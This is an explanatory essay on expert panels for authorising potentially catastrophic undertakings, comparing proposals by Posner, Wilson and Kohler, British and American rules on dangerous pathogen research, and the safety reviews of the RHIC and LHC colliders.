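# Expert panels for authorising the most dangerous technology undertakings: national, international or existing bodies

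## What an authorisation panel is and who has proposed one

An authorisation panel is a group of experts whom a regulator consults before deciding whether to permit work that could do catastrophic harm. Governments already take expert advice before they license medicines and nuclear reactors. Since the early 2000s, several lawyers and risk researchers have proposed extending the practice to experiments and technologies that could kill a large part or all of humanity. They disagree about who should appoint the experts, what should trigger a review and whether the experts' conclusions should be binding.

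A 2014 experiment illustrates the difficulty. Physicists of the CUORE collaboration cooled a copper vessel of one cubic metre and about 400 kilograms to about six thousandths of a degree Celsius above absolute zero. Nobody had ever made an object of that size so cold, and copper never gets that cold in nature. Arvidsson (2023), in a law thesis on what the safety dispute over the Large Hadron Collider (CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva) can teach about governing extinction risks, notes that a few writers had discussed the cooling as a possible danger because it was unprecedented. No theory linked it to any harm, and apparently nobody had written a risk assessment.

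Suppose the law had required a regulator's permission first. Its officials could hardly have judged the physics. The people who could were low-temperature physicists, a small community with an interest in seeing such experiments go ahead. The regulator would have needed to use their knowledge while limiting the influence of that interest, and a panel is one way to do both.

### The basic terms

An *undertaking* is a research project, experiment, product or deployment that needs permission because of the harm it could cause. *Authorisation* is the regulator's permission to begin or continue it. A regulator cannot convene experts for every laboratory in the country, so it sorts undertakings into *tiers* by possible harm, and the tier determines how much review each one gets. The applicant or its reviewers write a *risk assessment*, a document that estimates how likely and how severe the harm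 is.

The panel studies the case and gives an opinion. If the opinion is *advisory*, the regulator may depart from it, though the law may require the regulator to publish its reasons. If the opinion is *binding*, the regulator must follow it, so the experts in effect make the decision even though an official still signs the permit.

Two kinds of harm are especially important. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Spillover harm* is harm outside the state that authorises the undertaking. Any existential risk involves spillover harm, because the people who would die include billions with no say in that state's decision.

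One state can appoint a *national panel* and hold it to account. Several states, or an international organisation, can appoint an *international panel*. Governments can instead give the work to an *existing body*, an organisation set up for another purpose. A panel with foreign members is still national if one state appoints it and it answers to that state. A national or regional panel that reserves seats for foreign experts is a *mixed panel*.

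### Three proposals

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made the earliest of the three main proposals in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Arvidsson, Posner proposed that technologically advanced nations each pass a law requiring certain scientific projects to go before a Catastrophic-Risk Assessment Board. In the United States, this would be a federal board.

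In 2013 Wilson proposed a treaty instead, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. Wilson, who trained as a lawyer and worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted the treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, with room to add other technologies later. Its central institution would be a "body of experts" with powers in every state that joined.

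Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, published the third in March 2018. It is a prototype regulation, a model text that a legislature could adapt. An administration that Kohler calls the Authority would apply its 21 draft articles. According to Arvidsson, the articles cover risk assessment, the sorting of undertakings into risk classes, the procedural duties for each class, liability and whistle-blower protection.

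All three are only proposals, so they show what a lawyer would want such a system to contain but provide no evidence of how it would perform.

### What brings an undertaking before the experts

Posner would have a statute name the projects that must go to the board. The weak point of this approach is deciding which projects to name. When Posner considered a related idea, a special appeals court for scientific cases, he predicted "endless haggling" over whether a given case belonged there, and he doubted that anyone could write criteria separating catastrophic risks from lesser ones. Arvidsson sees the same problem with any legal duty that depends on a threshold of harm, because an applicant can argue that some people would survive the accident and that the special rules therefore do not apply. In the thesis, Arvidsson responds that the rules should apply if there is a chance that the accident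 would end humanity, without anyone having to prove that extinction is certain.

Under Article 6 of Kohler's prototype, the Authority may authorise certain undertakings before they proceed. Article 14 requires it to keep a registry of research and technology undertakings, and Article 15 creates a portal where people can anonymously submit information about an undertaking. A technician could therefore alert the Authority to a project that its managers had not disclosed. Article 9 obliges the Authority to investigate undertakings that may pose a risk, and Article 3(6) requires a "particularly thorough risk assessment" wherever research or technology might lead to human extinction. Arvidsson observes that the prototype offers little detail on what would make an assessment particularly thorough.

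The articles that Arvidsson sets out describe an Authority that registers, investigates and authorises through its own staff, and none of them provides for an outside panel. A panel would fit naturally between the thorough risk assessment and the authorisation, but a legislature using only these articles would have to add a rule on when the Authority must consult one.

In Wilson's proposal, the experts decide when to act. They must first find that the available data show "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeds the acceptable level, a phrase taken from the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle is that scientific uncertainty about a serious hazard can justify protective measures. Some treaties apply it much more strongly than others. The United Nations climate convention states only that uncertainty should not be an excuse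 for delay. World Trade Organization rules let a member restrict trade when the scientific evidence is insufficient, so each member sets its own level of protection. The convention on trade in endangered species goes further and requires its parties to act in the interest of the species when they are unsure. Wilson chose this last approach, in which uncertainty creates a duty to act, because an accident in the most permissive country would harm everyone else too.

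Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots built to search for oil underground. The body of experts reviews what is known about them and finds reasonable grounds for concern. All member states must then impose controls on the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers know more. The finding also shifts the burden of proof to the technology's proponents, who may go on developing or using it only if they rebut the concern.

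For risks that no amount of research can measure, Wilson gives the experts two further options. They can require precautions against the worst case regardless of its likelihood, such as an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons, provided the cost is modest and does not take money from other crucial investments. Or they can restrict the work until its defenders show that they can keep the damage below the catastrophic level. For instance, scientists might have to wait to synthesise certain highly lethal viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine would prevent deaths on a global scale.

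Posner's board would examine projects one at a time, whereas in the robot example Wilson's body would rule on a whole technology, and its ruling would bind every laboratory in every member state. Wilson's body could also require permits for particular activities, so it would probably examine individual projects too. To help the body learn what laboratories are doing, Wilson proposes that facilities above a threshold of danger register internationally, give notice of regulated activities and open their records to inspectors. The body or a subsidiary would set the threshold.

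### Who appoints the members and who they are

Posner's board is national, at least in its American form, and a state that passed such a law would make its own appointments. Kohler's Authority is an administration with a staff, and Article 9 requires it to ensure that all staff members are independent and have no personal stake in the undertakings they investigate. In the CUORE case, that rule would have excluded members of the collaboration. It is less clear whether it would have excluded a rival low-temperature physicist who hoped to run a colder experiment next.

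Wilson gives the most detail on membership. The body would consist of scientists, lawyers, government authorities, representatives of civil society and other experts, chosen for their expertise and for a fair geographical spread. Members would need special qualifications in at least one of the three technologies, and government members would also need to understand various domestic legal systems. Civil society members would tell the others what level of risk the public will accept and raise the question of whether society wants a technology at all. Wilson would also require a period of public comment before major decisions that are not urgent. Wilson does not specify whether states would nominate candidates, vote on them or leave the choice to some organisation.

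Wilson distrusts scientists as judges of their own work because the hope of profit or discovery, or the wish to outpace other groups, may influence them. Wilson cites CERN's assessment of its own collider as a warning. But the panel needs specialists, and most specialists in a young technology make their living building it. Including lawyers and civil society members makes the panel less dependent on one profession, but they cannot check a calculation and would probably defer to the same few specialists on technical points.

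Wilson wants an international body because controls in one country can drive dangerous work to another. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human being and threatened to move the work to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. Posner's scheme, in which each advanced nation has its own law, would still allow such moves to any nation that declines to legislate. But it requires much less of governments, since any one of them could set up a board without waiting for a treaty. Arvidsson leans towards a new international agency of scientists, lawyers, existential-risk scholars and government representatives, but lists reluctance to surrender sovereignty and lack of money among the obstacles.

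Some writers would have judges review experiments. Wilson suggests domestic "science courts" or an international court to which citizens could bring disputes, staffed by lawyers who understand the science. Arvidsson reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility of a scientifically literate judge who hears the case for and against an experiment, and that Ord expects very few experiments would fail such a review. But a court generally acts only after someone sues, and by then the machine for the experiment may be built and paid for. Arvidsson wants safety settled long before a project nears completion, which favours an agency that examines applications.

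### What force the answer has

Wilson's experts would make binding decisions. Their body would be modelled on the United States Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces regulations under statutory powers. The experts' tools would include permits, technical restrictions, compulsory impact statements and total bans. This makes the body more than a panel, because it would be the regulator rather than an adviser to one. States could override a decision by a majority or two-thirds vote of the parties, so a government that disliked a ruling against its own industry would have to persuade at least half of the other members. The body would need the same kind of vote to bring a new technology under the treaty.

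Kohler's Authority would also have strong powers, though the articles that Arvidsson describes give them to officials. Under Article 8, it can demand information, attach conditions to an undertaking, and stop it temporarily or permanently. A temporary stop can give the Authority time to investigate further. If a legislature added a panel to this scheme, it could make the panel's opinion advisory or binding without changing the other provisions. Arvidsson records that review by Posner's board would be compulsory, but does not say what would follow from an unfavourable finding.

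An authority created by one country's law has no power over a project in another. To address this, Kohler (2020), in *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, proposed two further measures, a multilateral agreement on urgent existential risk and "existential risk sanction clauses". Kohler argued that as the possible sanctions widened, states would lose more by refusing to cooperate, and that this could compel reluctant states to act. He conceded that the two measures together would not eliminate existential risk.

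### Kohler's trade-off rule

The prototype also contains a substantive rule that would shape any panel's work. Under Article 3(11), undertakings that carry an existential risk are "only acceptable when they remedy another existential risk with higher likelihood". Other benefits, such as knowledge, profit or even cures for diseases, do not count. Kohler justifies the rule by the size of the loss, since trillions of people or more might live over the coming millions of years if humanity avoids extinction.

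Arvidsson objects that the rule assumes someone can accurately assign probabilities to two existential risks, when doing so for one is already highly challenging. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A defender of Kohler could answer that the rule needs only a ranking, and that experts can sometimes tell which of two dangers is more likely without estimating either probability. This helps when one danger is much more likely than the other. But when honest estimates of each risk range over several orders of magnitude, the ranges will usually overlap, and then experts cannot rank the risks either.

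Even with perfect numbers, the rule could give the wrong answer. Suppose an undertaking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and is meant to counter another danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The other danger is ten times as likely to cause extinction, so the undertaking passes. But if the undertaking reduces that danger by only 5 per cent, it removes a risk of 1 in 20,000 and adds one of 1 in 10,000, which leaves humanity worse off. The comparison works only if "remedy" means removing the other danger entirely or almost entirely. A sounder rule would compare the risk the undertaking adds with the risk it removes, but this requires estimating a third uncertain quantity, the size of the reduction.

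The rule can sometimes be applied without estimating a second probability. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A secret report, LA-602, judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Arvidsson points out that Germany had already surrendered and Japan was near defeat, so the test was not needed to offset any other existential risk. Under Article 3(11), the Authority would have had to refuse the test if it accepted that the test carried an existential risk.

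That proviso matters because the article, as Arvidsson quotes it, sets no minimum probability. In 2008 the researcher Anders Sandberg supposed, for the sake of argument, that the Large Hadron Collider had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, and thought its benefits might still outweigh the danger. Kohler's rule would not let a regulator weigh the two, because it covers even a one-in-a-billion chance and the collider was not meant to prevent another catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees, who favours stricter thresholds for experiments that might cause extinction, has warned that the most extreme precaution would "utterly paralyse science".

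Arvidsson proposes that the reviewer ask whether the risk assessment is reliable enough for the stakes, which doesn't require estimating the probability of catastrophe. The reviewer would delay the undertaking if there were reasonable doubt.

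## Deciding which undertakings go before a panel

A regulator can sort undertakings into tiers by listing dangerous agents or techniques, setting a measurable threshold, or judging the possible harm of each case. The most developed examples are in biology. Britain has graded work with genetically modified organisms for more than two decades. The United States rewrote its rules on dangerous pathogen research in July 2026, and nobody yet knows how the new rules will work in practice.

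### Lists, thresholds and case-by-case judgement

A list is the easiest rule to apply. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approves a list that classifies biological agents for the rules on hazardous substances. An advisory committee on dangerous pathogens prepares the list, and the latest edition took effect on 24 March 2026 (HSE, 2026). A microbiologist can look up a virus in a minute, and an inspector can prove a breach without arguing about probabilities.

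A list of dangerous organisms omits any that its compilers did not think of, including those that do not exist until a laboratory makes them. A laboratory that wants to avoid review can switch to an unlisted relative of a listed virus. Lists of techniques have a similar gap. The UK Government's *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* exempt organisms altered solely by mutagenesis (inducing mutations rather than inserting genes) from nearly all their requirements. Two laboratories could therefore produce equally dangerous microbes by different techniques, and only one would need consent under these Regulations, though other safety laws might still cover the other laboratory's work.

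Thresholds suit hazards that grow with a measurable quantity, such as the energy of a particle beam or, in some proposals for AI, the computing power used to train a model. The CUORE experiment, which cooled copper, would have gone before a panel if the temperature limit had been a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, but not if it had been a thousandth. No theory linked cold copper to any harm, so a regulator would have had no reason to choose either figure. Applicants can also stay just under a limit, or split a project into parts that each fall below it. Quantity matters less when the hazard can multiply. According to HSE's *How do I notify?*, applicants must state the largest volume of microbes they will grow in each experiment, but a small flask of a contagious virus could start the same epidemic as a large tank.

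Case-by-case judgement can cover an organism that is not on any list. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the new American policy partly for this reason, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences will produce. But case-by-case judgement also creates uncertainty, because two honest experts may put the same proposal in different tiers. An applicant who wants to avoid a panel can also describe the aims modestly and predict a mild result, and a regulator will struggle to prove that the prediction was dishonest.

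### The British classes

The UK Regulations cover *contained use*, which means making, growing, storing or otherwise handling genetically modified organisms behind physical, chemical or biological barriers. They divide work with micro-organisms into four classes, and the laboratory classifies its own work.

The laboratory first sets a provisional level of risk, based on the harmful properties of the original organism and of the genetic material it plans to insert. It adjusts that level for the details of the work and for the surroundings that a leak would affect. It then chooses the containment measures it needs from tables in the Regulations, which show the level at which each measure becomes compulsory. The highest of those levels determines the class of the work. If four of a laboratory's five measures become compulsory at level 2 and one at level 3, the work is class 3. An applicant can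 therefore lower the class, and the amount of scrutiny, by leaving out a single demanding measure.

| Class | Risk | First work of this class at the premises | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Laboratory notifies HSE of the premises and may start on acknowledgement | No notification |
| 2 | Low | Laboratory notifies HSE and may start after 45 days unless HSE objects | Laboratory notifies HSE and may start on acknowledgement |
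| 3 | Moderate | Laboratory needs consent; decision due within 90 days | Laboratory needs consent; decision due within 45 days |
| 4 | High | Same as class 3 | Same as class 3 |

As HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?* explains, these periods run from HSE's acknowledgement, which is due within ten working days, and pause while HSE waits for further information. The most important boundary is between classes 2 and 3, because a first class 2 project can begin if officials do nothing for 45 days, whereas class 3 or 4 work cannot begin without written consent, however long officials take. HSE shares the power of consent with ministers, and together they must consider any comments the public sends within 30 days of the acknowledgement.

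According to HSE's *GMOs and the law*, the class does not depend on the purpose of the work, so a vaccine project gets no easier treatment. The classes also measure only the danger of the organism itself. Research funders separately consider whether someone could misuse the published results. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists work that alters the range of hosts a pathogen can infect as one example in its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*.

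No class of work goes automatically to an outside panel. For class 2 and above, the laboratory must get advice from a genetic modification safety committee, but the institution may run that committee itself. HSE can also consult its own expert committee, which advises on technical issues raised by individual notifications, according to HSE's *Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification (SACGM)*. This committee has no statutory basis, and the Regulations do not oblige HSE to consult it even on class 4 work, so a hard case may not reach the committee if officials do not recognise the difficulty.

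### The American rules from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the US government published a policy covering two categories of federally funded research. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, was work with listed agents and toxins that could produce certain dangerous results and that someone could misuse. Category 2 was work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, and both the researcher's institution and a federal department had to review it. Whether work fell into Category 2 therefore depended partly on a prediction of its result. Even so, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an article for an American federation of biology societies, described the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of pathogens.

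In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health then set out how it would terminate or suspend such funding, according to Kuiken's (2025) report for Congress, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

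The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), classifies research by its possible results, whatever the organism. It names seven results, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, an altered range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Research that seeks or achieves one of these results, or has a substantial risk of doing so, is *dangerous gain-of-function research* if it could also seriously damage society, for instance by causing more patients than hospitals can handle. Federal agencies may not fund it. Research that could produce one of the seven results, with similar consequences, is *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it only after a single government-wide panel, the independent third-party review body, has examined it.

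Two further categories concern work abroad. Agencies may not fund research in countries of concern, or research done outside the United States by institutions or individuals of concern. They must assess other risky projects in countries with inadequate oversight.

The panel reviews the middle tier because the government has already forbidden funding for the top one. It checks that proposals do not belong in the top tier. The funding agencies set up this panel, whereas the Life Sciences Research Security Board proposed in Congress would be an independent agency.

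The definitions can exclude research that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Research counts as having the potential for a given result only if relevant specialists would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", which rules out results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a virus that escapes and kills 10 million people. Specialists might well call that highly unlikely, and the proposal would then not go before the panel, although the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. Under the policy, assessments of possible harm also take into account the benefits of new vaccines and drugs, so a researcher with high hopes for a project may put it in a lower tier than a sceptic would.

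The policy had not taken effect by early October 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the starting date. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the panel and until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the departments issue their guidance and the review system exists. Some infectious disease experts object that the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

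### One experiment under both schemes

A university virologist might study a bat virus that nobody has found in people and that is on no official list. She might want to modify it to infect human cells, to learn whether related viruses could one day do the same.

In Britain, the laboratory would provisionally rate the risk as low based on the original virus, but its assessment must also cover the finished organism. Class 1 is unsuitable because the altered virus might cause disease. If the laboratory decides that it needs one measure that becomes compulsory at level 3, the work is class 3. The safety committee then gives its advice, and the laboratory sends HSE the assessment. If the premises have never housed class 3 or 4 work, HSE has 90 days to decide, with or without consulting its scientific committee. If the laboratory had rated the risk as low, it would have filed the project as class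 2 and could have started after 45 days unless officials spotted the error.

In the United States, the unlisted virus would have fallen outside Category 1 of the 2024 policy. The proposal would have reached a federal department only if reviewers expected the work to yield a pathogen with pandemic potential. Under the 2026 policy, it does not matter that the virus is unlisted. The experiment's stated aim is to alter the range of hosts, so if the new virus could also seriously harm society, the agency must refuse funding, which leaves the panel nothing to decide.

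Now suppose she proposes to grow the unmodified virus in human cells, where it might adapt by chance. The altered range of hosts is a possible side effect instead of the aim. The American scheme bans the more deliberate experiment, but this one goes to the panel, with a plan for preventing the change, if specialists think the change likely enough. Britain's contained-use rules require a review of the deliberate experiment but not this one, because it involves no genetic modification. Britain's other rules on pathogens could still apply.

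### Checking the applicant's classification

Both schemes begin with the applicant's own judgement, so it matters a great deal who checks it. For classes 2 to 4, the British authority must check whether the class is correct and the risk assessment is adequate. Checking is weakest for class 1, because HSE receives a summary of the assessment for the first class 1 project at new premises, but laboratories do not notify it of later ones. HSE notes that inspectors may look at class 1 work on site, but a laboratory that wrongly puts dangerous work in class 1 avoids the routine check that would expose the mistake.

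The American policy involves more people in screening applications before they are funded. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal meets either gain-of-function definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. In doubtful cases, a review committee of at least five people with no conflict of interest helps to analyse the risks. The funding agency then reviews the researcher's statement for every proposal it is considering. Each year, the panel may also randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that say a proposal meets neither definition.

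Offenders can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a summary for lawyers, warns of liability under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the federal government. Researchers also risk penalties if they fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous. Cautious researchers therefore have good reason to declare doubtful cases, which would send more proposals to the panel.

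Risk can also change after work begins. A British laboratory must immediately tell the authority about any change or new information that significantly affects the risk. If the class stays the same, the report amends the original notification. The laboratory can continue working while officials read the report, though they can suspend the work at any time. A rise to class 3 requires a new notification and consent.

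American researchers must halt their work if its gain-of-function risk increases. If the work may now fall in the forbidden tier, they must also notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Stopping first is safer because by the time anyone reports that a virus is more dangerous than expected, it already exists. But the rule depends on researchers noticing the change and reporting it, even though this interrupts their own projects.

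### How a panel is overloaded or bypassed

HSE's scientific committee has little time for individual cases. According to HSE's *Recruitment of Chair and Independent Members*, it meets two or three times a year, and its unpaid members each give about four days a year, while the chair gives about eight. With a chair and eight members, that makes roughly 40 days a year. If HSE sent it 20 cases, each would get two days of one person's time, even before allowing for the guidance the committee also has to write. Its meetings are four to six months apart, so HSE may have to consult members between meetings when a decision is due in 90 days.

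The American panel has a larger workload because it serves every federal agency that funds life sciences research. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 when an agency head requests an expedited review for a declared emergency or a project critical to national security. It may also audit negative statements. If researchers filed 10,000 in a year, auditing the full 25 per cent would mean about ten audits every working day. The panel would probably audit far fewer, which would weaken the check on researchers who misclassify their work.

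Broad applications can also keep experts from reviewing individual experiments. British authorities may accept one notification for a connected programme of work, which saves time but makes it easier to add a riskier experiment later. To limit this risk, the Health and Safety Executive tells applicants to set boundaries on the programme and to assess its most hazardous organism in detail.

In the United States, the simplest way to avoid the panel is to use private money. The British Regulations apply whoever pays for the work, but the American policy binds institutions through the terms of their federal funding. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, so the report may come after an experiment has finished. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. A private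 company with no federal money could therefore run the bat virus experiment without submitting it to the panel, unless another law required a permit.

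## What the panel is asked and what force its answer has

The regulator has to tell the panel what it wants to know. The obvious question, "Is this safe?", combines three others. The first is how likely the harm is. The second is whether the risk assessment is reliable, meaning that its theory, data and calculations are good enough to support its conclusion. The third is whether the risk is acceptable, given the undertaking's potential benefits and who would suffer if it went wrong.

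Experts have special authority on likelihood and reliability, but not on acceptability. A nuclear physicist knows what happens when gold nuclei collide and can tell a careful calculation from a careless one, but is no better qualified than other citizens to decide how many lives a society should risk to learn more about matter.

Scientists have sometimes decided all three questions themselves. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime atomic bomb project. By her account, Compton would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent notes that LA-602, the secret report on igniting the atmosphere, contains no such estimate.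 Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton made up the number "off the top of his head". If Buck reported him correctly, Compton had chosen a limit for everyone alive and then compared it with a figure that had no basis.

### The 1999 collider reviews

The best-documented case concerns two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, smashes heavy nuclei together at close to the speed of light. As it neared completion in 1999, newspapers asked whether it could destroy the planet.

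The scenario reviewers studied most closely involved *strange matter*. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. Some physicists had suggested that it might be more stable than normal matter. If so, and a collision produced a small, negatively charged lump of it (a *strangelet*), the lump might attract nearby nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing.

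Wit Busza and three colleagues reviewed the danger in the report that Brookhaven used, and a panel at CERN, which planned similar collisions, wrote another. Besides theoretical arguments, both groups used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years, often at very high energies, without destroying it. Strangelets made in space would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers do not see stars exploding often enough for that to be common.

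Observations like these give an upper limit on the risk. A higher risk would probably have left visible traces, but the true risk could be anywhere below the limit, including zero. Kent multiplied several of the limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to find the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the evidence allowed. The table applies the same calculation to all five limits.

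| Review and assumptions | Upper limit over RHIC's ten-year run | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza's group, intermediate | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN panel, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| CERN panel, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

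These are the revised figures for Busza's group. In their first version, the most cautious limit was about 1 in 10,000, which they wrote still left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN panel called its main result "safe and stringent" and added that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow. The panel's limit is 2 in a billion per year, so over 500 million years the evidence would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

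After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring descriptions. In their revised paper they said they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable, and they rested their case for safety on the theoretical arguments. Leaving that decision to others was sensible, but the change came late. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get them authorised again, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

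### Who should set the limit

Kent's main argument is that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. No government would have allowed RHIC to run if engineers had known it would kill 120 members of the public, for instance through a radiation leak. The evidence from nature was therefore too weak to justify the experiment by itself. Kent did not claim that anyone was likely to die, and he left open whether the theoretical arguments were enough. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

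Kent also compared the collider with nuclear waste disposal. Britain's radiation protection board wanted the annual risk from a disposal site brought below one in a million, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than a group of five, so the same standard would limit the risk of a global catastrophe to 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, a million times stricter than one in a billion. If future generations count equally and humanity could last another billion years, the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

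People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial extinction risk may be tolerable if it is smaller than the risk of an asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hitting the Earth, which is about one in a billion per year. Kent doubted this, since an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

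The asteroid test and Kent's strictest limit differ by a factor of about ten trillion. The difference lies in how much weight to give future people, scientific knowledge and avoidable harm, so a regulator could not choose between them by measuring strange matter. Kent accepted that a cost-benefit analysis might support looser limits than his. But he wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, so that whichever scientists a laboratory happened to consult could not set them afterwards.

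### The Large Hadron Collider

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times while the collider was under construction. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make one if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through *Hawking radiation*, a process that theory predicts but no experiment has confirmed. In 2004 one of the pioneers of that theory questioned it.

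CERN then commissioned more work, and in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an analysis. They argued that black holes would decay, and that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge. They also considered stable, neutral black holes, which under some assumptions would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last. Under other assumptions, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see.

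Mangano worked at CERN and sat on the LHC Safety Assessment Group, which CERN's management had set up in 2007. All five of its members came from CERN's theory division. Giddings was not an employee, but CERN had already approved a future visiting position for him.

The conclusion became firmer at each level of the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The Safety Assessment Group, relying on their paper, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's report as "proof" of safety. A year earlier, CERN's chief scientific officer had told the *New Yorker* that officials had been instructed to call the probability zero instead of very small. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety review, said in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray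 argument always resolved the worry. He still thought the public was entitled to see it demonstrated.

Johnson acknowledges that none of this makes the physics wrong. But it means that a regulator who received only the final report would have learned little about how the conclusion had changed, or how much of it depended on people with a stake in the answer.

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt CERN's collider. They sued the US Department of Energy, among others, because the United States had helped to pay for it. According to Arvidsson, they asked for at least four to six months to check CERN's newest safety review for mistakes. The court dismissed the case, finding that American involvement was too limited for US environmental law to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, finding that the feared harm was speculative. Neither court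 decided whether the safety argument was sound. A panel reviewing the plans before construction could have given critics time to check it.

### Allowing for mistakes in the argument

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning behind RHIC's safety, which took the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions are harmless. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. If such disasters were common, most planets would be gone, but the few remaining observers would all find that theirs had survived, and would have much the same evidence as we do. This is called an *observation selection effect*.

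Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it by using estimates of when habitable planets formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion therefore held, but RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed the problem.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the episode to make a general point. When scientists calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the condition that their argument is correct. The probability that a regulator needs must also include the chance that it is not:

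P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

- X means that the catastrophe occurs, and P(X) is its overall probability.
- A means that the argument in the risk assessment is sound, and P(A) is the probability that it is.
- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure that a risk assessment normally contains.
- ¬A means that the argument is unsound, and P(¬A) is the probability of that, or 1 − P(A).
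- P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so the panel gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound. Even if it is unsound, the disaster remains unlikely, and the panel puts that at one in 1,000 too. The calculation is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

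The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Recalculating the original estimate as one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but an independent argument for safety could reduce it a great deal.

The result is very sensitive to P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. Nobody knows how to measure this term, and Ord and his co-authors admit that it is the hardest to estimate. If the panel put it at one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion. They say more about P(¬A), the chance that the argument is unsound. If every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers might need retracting. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but the CERN panel's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and a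 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance of error. An error does not always overturn the conclusion, as Tegmark and Bostrom's correction shows.

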